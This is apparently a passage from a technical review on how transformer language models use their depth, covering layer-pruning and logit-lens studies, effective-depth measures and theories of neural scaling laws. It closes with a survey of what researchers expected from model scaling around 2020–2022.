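Another way to study depth is to take one trained network and measure what each layer contributes. Residual connections make this fairly easy, because the vector that reaches the output is a sum:

final vector = embedding + contribution of layer 1 + … + contribution of layer L.

Researchers can remove a layer by leaving out its contribution. The later layers still run, but on a changed input, so removing an early layer can disturb every layer after it.

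Researchers can also read out a prediction before the last layer. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector after an intermediate layer. This gives the probabilities the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. A middle layer may hold the right information in a form that the output matrix can't use, so a refinement called the tuned lens first applies a linear map trained separately for each layer.

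Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. Suppose the vector entering a layer is (3, 4). If the layer adds (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way, the similarity between the two is 1 and the layer has strengthened what was there. Adding (−0.6, −0.8) gives a similarity of −1 and partly erases it. Adding (−0.8, 0.6), at a right angle, gives 0 and writes something new. Real layers usually mix these, so the similarity can be near zero even when a layer does some erasing and some strengthening.

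### Removing half of the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. In each model, they found the block of n consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, cut it out, and connected the layers on either side. They then repaired some of the damage with a little further training, which they call healing.

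Accuracy on the exam questions of MMLU stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to about 25 per cent, the score for guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Meta's Llama 2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and about 20 per cent in the Qwen models. The blocks of layers that changed the vector least were usually in the deeper part of the network, though the last layer changed it a great deal. Removing the deepest layers except the last, then training the model a little further, worked almost as well as searching for the best block to remove.

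After healing, the loss on ordinary web text instead rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, including through the range where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Removing any layers lowered scores on mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and on choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag). Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store most of the knowledge needed for exam questions, while the deeper ones matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning. The large fraction of removable layers is therefore partly a result of using MMLU as the test.

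### What the later layers contribute

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied a newer model, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the vector it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and grew again in the last few layers. Also around the middle, the layers changed from mostly erasing what was in the vector to mostly strengthening it.

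Some of this decline comes from the design of transformers that normalise before each sub-layer, because their running sum grows with depth. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after 64 layers has a length of about 8, and the next layer can change it by only about an eighth of its length. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers penalise large weights.

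Csordás and colleagues found more direct evidence by skipping layers. When they skipped one in the second half of the model, the layers above it computed nearly the same things, but the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. They also skipped layers only for the first part of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the first half of the model had a large effect on those tokens, but skipping most layers in the second half had almost none. The later layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction without producing intermediate results that the model reuses.

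Later layers can change an early prediction completely. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the most likely next token was one of the ten most common tokens in English more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third at the output. About 80 per cent of these early predictions differed from the final one.

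On MMLU, the letters of the possible answers usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which letter ranked first. Gupta and colleagues checked this by taking the vector from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserting it at the same layer while the model was processing an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers. The choice among the letters, which determines whether the answer is right, therefore happened largely in the half of the network that Csordás and colleagues describe as refinement.

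Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained Qwen models of different depths. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's vectors from the shallower model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar work over more, smaller steps. If its extra layers did something new after completing the shallower model's work, we would expect the shallower model to match the lower part of the deeper one.

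### How many layers count as effective

Effective depth is the number of layers that contribute substantially to a trained model's output, according to a chosen measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, calculated it in three ways for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The first measure counts the layers up to the point where they switch from erasing existing features to strengthening them. The other two use the logit lens, which converts a layer's intermediate state into token probabilities. One counts the layers until the KL divergence from the final probabilities drops below half its maximum, and the other counts them until the five most likely tokens first overlap by more than 30 per cent with the final five. The table gives the results on GSM8K for the versions trained to follow instructions.

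| Parameters | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | Half of maximum difference | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

(Hu and colleagues number layers from zero and add 1 before calculating the percentage.)

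By the first measure, the effective share of layers stays at about 70 to 75 per cent as the models grow. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers, which agrees with the comparison of two Qwen models. The share was about the same in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, so their better answers probably come from using more tokens rather than more computation per token.

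Measures of how much depth a model leaves unused disagree. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 17 of the 64 layers are ineffective by one measure and only 3 by another. The lens-based measures can also be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the effective depth by the KL measure was 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on a set of difficult contest problems, and 1 on GSM8K. A claim that a model uses some percentage of its depth therefore means little unless it states how that percentage was defined. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs more robust measures.

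### Whether harder problems use more layers

If layers built on each other's results, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in mathematics problems of varying difficulty and in questions that chain several facts together, but did not find it. Hu and colleagues found nearly the same effective depth on HellaSwag, grade-school mathematics and contest problems.

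*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reached a partly different conclusion with a more controlled task, which used short, program-written stories about families. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to supply the word for what Elizabeth is to Michael. Longer stories require up to ten such steps. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to work it out in one pass through its layers.

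The tests covered models with 117 million to 14 billion parameters and no special training for the task. In some of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the right answer several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were also bad at the task.

Curth and colleagues then changed one relationship in a story and put back the original vector at a single token, one layer at a time. If putting it back at the changed word restores the original answer, the information needed from that word has not yet moved to other tokens by that layer. In longer stories, this movement generally started at earlier layers, so the models used more of their layers to combine the information.

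The effect was clearer after fine-tuning. When Curth and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, the answers to harder stories appeared later in the network, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories longer than those they had trained on. Making restricted adjustments to the attention matrices alone avoided both problems. Those models still used more layers to combine information for longer stories, but under the logit lens, answers to easy and hard stories appeared at about the same depth.

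Averaging may explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and even a difficult solution contains many easy ones. Gupta and colleagues found that models' predictions settle in earlier layers for punctuation and words like "the" than for nouns and verbs. In answers that take several tokens, such as the name of a city, the first token needed more layers than the rest. If only a few tokens in a long solution need extra depth, the average will change very little.

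### Layers added during training

Kapl and colleagues show that the use of later layers also depends on how a model is trained. They built models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters in two ways. Some had all their layers from the start. Others began with four layers, and at intervals the researchers inserted four more in the middle, copied from existing layers. The copies diverged as training continued. Both kinds ended with the same depth and width, but the models that grew trained 29 per cent faster because they were smaller for part of the time.

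MIDAS and LIDAS are two rules for choosing which layers to copy. LN-Scaling is a different remedy that scales down the normalised values in deeper layers. The last column is for a set of simple artificial reasoning tasks.

| 1.7 billion parameters | Held-out loss | Word problems solved | Reasoning tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.75% | 34.84% |
| Grown, MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07% | 40.88% |
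| Grown, LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59% | 47.34% |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.38% |

The grown models had almost the same loss as the ordinary one but did better on reasoning. They also used their later layers more. On one of the reasoning tasks, readouts from the ordinary model were close to their final accuracy by layer 18, while those from the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers hurt performance more in the grown models. Later layers can therefore be useful in a transformer of this design.

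The LN-Scaling model solved nearly 10 percentage points more of the reasoning tasks than the ordinary model, even though it used its later layers less by the measures of Kapl and colleagues, so better reasoning does not always come from better use of depth. The results were also mixed at 360 million parameters, where MIDAS solved 28.18 per cent of those tasks and the ordinary model 30.06 per cent, although MIDAS did better after further training on mathematical text.

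### Loss in inverse proportion to depth

Liu and colleagues tried to find a formula for what depth contributes to the loss. They took the Chinchilla formula and split its term for model size into one for width and one for depth:

loss = E + a/width^0.98 + b/layers^1.2 + c/data^0.30.

The exponent estimates come from about 200 of the Chinchilla training runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from a figure. The depth exponent is compatible with 1, given its uncertainty of 0.3. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

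Averaging could produce an exponent of 1. Suppose each of L layers independently estimates the whole correction the vector needs, with an error of typical size 1, and adds 1/L of that estimate. The combined error is then about 1/√L, as it would be for the average of L independent measurements. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/L. Going from 16 to 64 layers would halve the error, from 0.25 to 0.125, and reduce this part of the loss to a quarter.

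Measurements inside real models roughly match this account. In Pythia models of different depths, the angle by which a typical middle layer turned the vector was inversely proportional to the number of layers. Neighbouring layers also made changes that had little in common, whereas the changes would be similar if the network followed a smooth path in small steps.

Liu and colleagues tested the smooth-path explanation with small networks of 6 to 48 layers, trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When the 128-layer network's layers were all the same, which creates a smooth path, the exponent rose towards 3 as training finished. When its layers were independent of each other, the exponent stayed near 1. An exponent of 1 also appeared on the smooth path if training stopped early, so finding that exponent isn't enough to prove that layers average their errors. Liu and colleagues say they cannot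 rule out other mechanisms.

They also don't rule out some division of labour among layers. When a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model completed a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, one group of layers seemed to retrieve facts about the building and a later group seemed to pick out the city. The layers within each group could still be averaging, and extra layers would then make the groups larger without adding new ones.

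The formula also helps explain why shape had so little effect in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. Suppose both exponents are 1 and the number of parameters is fixed. The sum of the two terms is smallest when the width term is twice the depth term, say 2 units and 1 unit. Halving the depth makes the network 1.41 times as wide, so the terms become 1.41 and 2, and their sum rises from 3 to 3.41. Doubling the depth gives 2.83 and 0.5, or 3.33. The part of the loss due to limited size therefore rises by 11 to 14 per cent. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, that part is about 0.36 of a total of 2.5 nats in a model with a billion parameters, so the total rises by only about 2 per cent. Two networks can also have almost the same loss because one is too shallow and the other too deep, so a shape in between may still be better.

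With both exponents at 1, the best width grows in proportion to the depth. This differs from Levine and colleagues' logarithmic relation, and Liu and colleagues say the proportionality isn't exact in practice. Their evidence comes from runs that Hoffmann and colleagues designed to compare model sizes and amounts of data, so this tests depth less directly than training several shapes at each size would.

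### Why a removable layer may still have been useful

If layers average out each other's errors, removing any one of them does little harm, just as the average of 32 thermometers in a room barely changes if one breaks. By the inverse relation, going from 32 layers to 31 raises the depth part of the loss by only about 3 per cent, but going from 32 to 16 doubles it. Showing that any single layer is dispensable therefore does not show that they can all be removed together.

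A pruned model also keeps what it learned while it was deeper. Gradient descent trained its remaining layers together with the ones that Gromov and colleagues later removed, and the removed layers may have helped the others reach good values. Similarly, normalisation matters a great deal for training deep transformers, but researchers have removed it from trained GPT-2 models with little loss in performance. To find out whether the extra layers were worth their compute, one would have to train a shallower network from scratch with the same budget, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they compared 6 layers with 48.

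Among 132 openly available base models from different developers, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones generally scored higher on a public leaderboard, and depth still predicted the score after they controlled for other factors related to scale. But developers who build deeper models may also use better data or tune their training more carefully, and the correlation can't separate those advantages from the effect of depth.

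## Theories of why loss falls with size and what depth makes possible

A forecaster who extends a fitted curve to a model a thousand times larger assumes that whatever produced the curve will still operate at that size, so it would help to know the cause. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review, described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood, though it identified at least three explanations for the case where only one resource is scarce.

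### Cutting a surface into smaller pieces

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as an approximation to an unknown smooth function. Suppose the function has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and we cut the space of inputs into N small cubes with sides of length s. Then N = s^(−d). If we approximate the function by a flat or sloping piece inside each cube, the piece misses only the function's curvature, so the error is proportional to s². The squared error is therefore

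loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

A network with N parameters and the activation function max(0, x) computes a piecewise linear function. The usual loss for language models behaves the same way above its irreducible level.

With two inputs, halving the sides of the cubes requires 4 times as many cubes and cuts the squared error to a sixteenth. With 20 inputs, the same improvement requires about a million times as many. Images and texts have far more than 20 inputs, so the theory must also assume that the network first maps its data onto a surface with few dimensions. Photographs of one chair on a turntable contain thousands of pixels, but they vary along only one dimension, the angle. The number of dimensions that matter, called the intrinsic dimension, replaces d in the formula.

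Sharma and Kaplan estimated this dimension, d, from the vectors inside trained networks. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a fraction 2^(−d) of points, which is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten. When they trained small networks to imitate random ones with 2 to 19 inputs, the scaling exponents closely matched 4/d. The exponent also matched for a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, although the trends on some other image collections were less regular. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) gives a simple example that does not follow this rule.

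For language, the theory's prediction matches the measured exponent poorly. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured would require an intrinsic dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan found more than 90 in the smallest GPT-2, which would give an exponent of at most 0.044. They consider this consistent with the theory because a function with simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. In one of their tests, the target was a sum of two functions with three inputs each, and the loss fell at the rate for three dimensions, not six. On that reading, the intrinsic dimension sets only a lower limit on the exponent. The measured dimension is also uncertain, since the method is less reliable above about 20 dimensions and gave a dimension of about 7 on vectors from a single passage of text.

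The real mismatch is probably larger, because the theory concerns the loss above its irreducible level, while the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit with no term for that level. The refitted Chinchilla formula includes such a term and has an exponent of 0.348 for model size, which corresponds to only 11 or 12 dimensions.

Sharma and Kaplan also expected different designs to have similar exponents on the same data, as LSTMs and transformers seemed to have in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues later found different exponents for compute. This could fit the theory if the transformer maps text onto a surface with fewer dimensions, but none of these researchers measured that.

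### The same argument for data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to the amount of data. If D examples are spread randomly over a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest known one is proportional to D^(−1/d). If the network interpolates smoothly between examples, its loss should again fall with an exponent of about 4/d. Bahri and colleagues prove a weaker result, an upper limit on the loss with an exponent of 1/d. Under the smooth-interpolation argument, model size and data should have equal exponents, and the two are nearly equal in the refitted Chinchilla formula.

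The loss follows a different rule when one resource is fixed and the other becomes plentiful. It approaches a plateau, and its distance from the plateau should shrink as 1/D for a fixed model or 1/width for a fixed dataset, because the remaining variation comes from the random choice of examples or initial weights and averages out. Bahri and colleagues confirmed exponents close to 1 for several kinds of network and data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two rules operate together, with an exponent that depends on the data for the scarce resource and an exponent of 1 for the plentiful one.

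The evidence for 4/d on real images was less clear, but the data exponent does seem to depend mainly on the structure of the inputs. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader ones, the exponent did not change, but it changed a lot when they added noise to the images.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, each of which a model has either learned or not. It also assumes that models learn the most frequently useful ones first, and that this frequency follows a power law, with the k-th one helping on a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

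If α is 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and multiplying these numbers by 0.608 makes them add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and lacking that skill adds 1 nat to the loss on that prediction.

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need the last of them | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.0579 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.00605 |
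| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.000608 |

After the first few skills, learning ten times as many cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. Each tenfold increase makes the last skill learned a hundred times rarer, but the loss falls only tenfold because so many rare skills remain. The loss follows a power law with exponent α, even though each skill is learned all at once.

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is also α. Loss falls more slowly with data. If a model needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it, it needs about 16,000 training examples in total to learn the tenth skill and 1.6 million to learn the hundredth, so learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much data. In general the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is 0.5 here.

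Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, and each is to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. Small networks learned most subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory's exponents were only roughly right. For training steps, it predicted 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates this exponent, and proposes an alternative in which learning one skill sets off the next, like dominoes.

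To test the idea on language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups looked like real skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The researchers expected group sizes to fall with an exponent of −1.08, based on how loss fell across six Pythia models (a seventh did not fit the trend). They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

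This is a weak test, because a range from −1.04 to −1.44 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about five times as many skills if α were 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if it were 0.04. The same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4.

The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. The original Chinchilla formula had the exponents in this order, but the correction reversed it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that existing measurements are too inconsistent to settle whether the prediction holds. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The loss on most individual tokens improves at several model sizes, so either most predictions use many skills or learning is gradual. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026)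 cites newer work that separated the examples into groups and found sudden improvements hidden in the average loss. This supports the existence of jumps, but not the particular frequencies the theory assumes for skills.

### Predicting an exponent from the text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of text to calculate the exponent for how loss falls with the amount of data, which neither earlier theory did. The argument starts from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured relation between two positions is about 1/√P, and a model can't learn relations weaker than that. If the strength of relations falls with distance n as n^(−β), the model can use context up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).

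Longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks towards its limit as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

loss above the irreducible level ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

With β = 1 and γ = 0.3, chosen for easy arithmetic, a hundred times as much text extends the usable context tenfold and halves the reducible loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. On both datasets, the predicted exponents matched the learning curves of two kinds of transformer, especially when the models could read long contexts. This is a stronger test than the earlier theories passed on language, since the formula has no constant to adjust after seeing the learning curves. However, they had to train models to estimate γ, so the prediction doesn't come from the raw text alone. They also assume that a network quickly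 learns to use whatever context its data supports, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Their formula doesn't cover model size.

It is still unclear whether power-law scaling requires a power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a result on random walks, where the loss followed a power law although the data had no obvious one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines this and questions how well such simplified models represent natural language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling from the growth of vocabulary and uncertainty in text, but does not explain why language has those statistics.

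### Separate terms for depth and width

The theories so far treat a model's size as one number. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a problem simple enough to separate the effects of depth and width. The model receives a list of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule and must predict the output for a new input. The rule changes with every list, so the model must infer it from the list, without changing its parameters. In the solution that training finds, each attention layer in effect performs one step of gradient descent on an estimate of the rule.

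Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A gradient step of size 1 removes all the error in the first direction but leaves 0.9 of it in the second. If each layer takes one step, ten layers leave 0.35 of the error in the second direction, and it takes 44 to get below 0.01. But if the directions are the same in every list, the model can store them in its weights and take a step ten times as large in the second direction. One layer is then enough, provided the list is long. When Bordelon and colleagues rotated the directions at random for each list, the model couldn't store them, and depth helped even with unlimited examples. They also found that the shallow solution's loss rose when the directions changed after training.

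For the rotated case they derive

loss ≈ c_1/steps^(β/(2+β)) + c_2/width^(νβ) + c_3/layers^β + c_4/context^(νβ),

where "steps" is the number of training steps and "context" the number of examples in the list. ν describes how quickly the variance shrinks from one direction to the next, and β is larger when less of the rule depends on the low-variance directions. The best balance keeps the width and depth terms in proportion, so the number of layers should grow as width^ν. With ν = 1, depth and width should grow together.

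The form resembles the fit by Liu and colleagues, in which the exponents for width and depth were both close to 1. The theory would give similar exponents if β and ν were also near 1, but β and ν describe artificial regression problems and have no established counterpart in text. The depth term also need not follow a power law, since Liu and colleagues mention theories in which it shrinks exponentially.

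The simplified model differs greatly from a language model. It has no feed-forward networks, its attention omits the softmax, its inputs are random numbers, and in the main analysis all layers share the same weights. Bordelon and colleagues show that the results hold when layers have separate weights, and that depth also helped in experiments with ordinary softmax attention, but those models were still solving linear regression. Probably only the qualitative result carries over to language models, which is that the value of depth depends on how varied the training problems are.

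### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Other theories concern which problems a transformer can solve at all. Suppose a text says which of five cups a ball is under, then lists a long series of swaps, and the next token should be the ball's final position. A 12-layer transformer computes this prediction in 12 rounds, whether the list contains ten swaps or 10,000.

Following the swaps one at a time would take one round per swap. But a transformer processes all positions at once, so its layers could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as in the parallel scan that some recurrent networks use. The number of rounds would then grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so about a million swaps would take 20 rounds.

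William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can take a majority vote over many inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot follow five cups through lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. The limit applies only when inputs can be arbitrarily long, because a large enough network could store all the answers for lists up to some maximum length.

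A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve the cup problem and any other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could solve by reading the input once. Bordelon and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 work as showing, in theory and in experiments, that adding depth has a clear advantage over adding width for such problems.

A model can also get around the limit by writing intermediate steps. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each new token needs only the previous position and the next swap. Each written token also runs all the layers again, so 1,000 tokens give a 12-layer model 12,000 rounds in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that adding a number of written steps logarithmic in the input length adds little power, while a polynomial number lets a transformer solve every problem that an ordinary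 computer can solve in polynomial time.

### Why a possible solution may not be learned

These proofs establish whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them when they do. For example, some transformer can tell whether a sequence of fixed length contains an odd number of ones. One attention step that weights every position equally gives the proportion of ones, and a wide enough feed-forward network can turn that into "odd" or "even". Yet the transformer that Danieli and colleagues trained on this problem did little better than guessing.

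Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, used images to test the gap between the solutions a network can represent and those it learns. He trained one network, used it to label new pictures, and trained other networks of seven sizes to imitate it. The four largest could have reproduced the first network exactly. But the error stopped improving before the imitators reached the size of the original, so the remaining error had to come from limited data or imperfect training rather than limited size. This result is also a reason for caution about Sharma and Kaplan's theory, which attributes the loss to what a network of a given size can approximate.

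A limit on what a network can compute may also hardly affect its average loss. If one token in 10,000 depends on a long chain of swaps, and the model's loss is 3 nats higher on those tokens, the average rises by 0.0003 nats. The proofs concern whether a network gets every case right, while the loss weights cases by how often they occur. A model could therefore stay on its scaling curve while failing completely at long sequential problems.

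### Where the trends should bend

All of these theories allow the total loss to level off at the irreducible loss, but they don't give its value for ordinary text. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the largest size at which the power law holds grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, which would explain why the trend for language is so long. They also suggest that the surface might have some very thin dimensions that only very large models could use. The loss would then fall at a different rate, but they don't say at what size this would happen.

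In the skill model, if the list of skills is finite, the reducible loss falls faster than the power law predicts as the model nears the end of the list. If the worked example had only 1,000 skills, a model that had learned 900 would have about a tenth of the predicted reducible loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to predicting where loss will depart from its trend. If a model can read only 1,000 tokens, its loss should depart from the trend once it has enough data to use relations between words 1,000 tokens apart, an amount researchers could estimate from the text. Extending the model's context should then postpone the departure. The theory of Bordelon and colleagues predicts that a model made only wider will stop improving when its depth becomes the limit, but the constants needed to calculate the width at which this happens are unknown for language. None of these theories yet gives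 a model size or an amount of compute at which the loss of today's large language models should depart from its trend.

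## What researchers expected at the time

Nobody in 2020 could derive from theory how far the loss would keep falling, so researchers mostly relied on judgement when predicting what larger models would do. The people who told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the models had surprised them were recalling events several years old, and later events may have influenced their memories. Statements, surveys and forecasts from the time are better evidence, and they suggest that few researchers were surprised when larger models predicted text better, while more were surprised by how long the improvement lasted and by what the models could then do.

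### Bigger was supposed to be better

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues called it "widely believed" that training larger models on more data should improve accuracy. This was their impression rather than a survey result, but other papers of the time also treated gains from size as expected. However, Hestness and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet concluded that error should fall as a power law in most fields. They mention a 2017 study of images that concluded that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data.

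Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and that this helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it eventually win. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) quotes his conclusion that such methods are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". That conclusion gives no date, so one could accept it and still think that transformers would soon stop improving and that another general method would replace them.

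### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen applied this kind of reasoning to language models in 2020. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design they can enlarge fairly uniformly, such as self-attention, they only need to train ever larger networks. Increasingly sophisticated behaviour would follow, because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its data.

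The argument depends on what a model must learn to keep lowering its loss. By Branwen's rough figures, random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers that to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, while people predicting text reach about 0.7.

As a model's predictions approach human accuracy, the remaining errors are ones like describing a character as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. Correcting them hardly changes the average loss. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. A model that matched human predictions would therefore have to keep track of people, causes and arguments, and if the loss keeps falling with size, a large enough model should be able to do this.

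Branwen had not found this argument convincing before GPT-3. A model might need more text than exists, or it might use its extra capacity to memorise facts without learning to reason. The argument describes what a model with a very low loss could do, but doesn't show that anyone could afford to train one. Despite the published scaling laws, Branwen had also suspected that the curves were already starting to bend. GPT-3 was a surprise both because it stayed on the trend and because it could do new things.

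In the essay, Branwen asks whether anyone had predicted, with numbers, that these abilities would appear at this size, and answers, "Not that I know of." Branwen also concludes that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss had fallen by only about a quarter. A forecaster who relied on the essay would have misjudged how much ability a given drop in loss brings.

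### What the sceptics doubted

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

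Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, was more concerned with reliability. He argued that GPT-3 wrote fluently but did not reliably understand the world, and he doubted that more training of the same kind would fix this. Neither objection implies that the loss will stop falling.

The pseudonymous nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, accepted even more of the enthusiasts' case, agreeing that more compute and data would lower the loss, perhaps indefinitely, and that a model that understood every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. But nost questioned how quickly models would improve. The scaling curves would matter a great deal if a noticeably smarter model took ten times as much compute, but not if it took 10^100 times as much.

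Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was much smarter than GPT-2. The blogger nostalgebraist thought their evidence was poor, because they had mostly tested the models with prompts, and a larger model may score higher just because it is better at identifying the intended task. BERT-Large, a transformer about 500 times smaller, did about as well on most tasks after further training on each one as GPT-3 did from examples in a prompt. Either prompting failed to show much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra parameters had added surprisingly little.

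nost had read many thousands of samples and thought that larger models wrote for longer before producing something absurd, but that their errors were just as absurd. In one GPT-3 plot summary, Dumbledore dies and later appears in the hospital wing. nost predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine writing tasks, but their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would achieve little.

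nost wrote this in July 2021. In November, on publishing the draft, nost added that some of it was already out of date. The essay had said that abilities almost never appear suddenly with size, but preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks where performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

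These arguments came from people with strong views. Michael and colleagues surveyed a wider group in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. Their results cover 327 people, about 5 per cent of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

One survey statement was that scaled-up versions of established techniques, given the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem" in language processing. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly. They then predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 0–20 per cent and 20–40 per cent.

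Only 17 per cent agreed with the statement, but the average prediction was that 47 per cent would. No other question in the survey had such a large gap.

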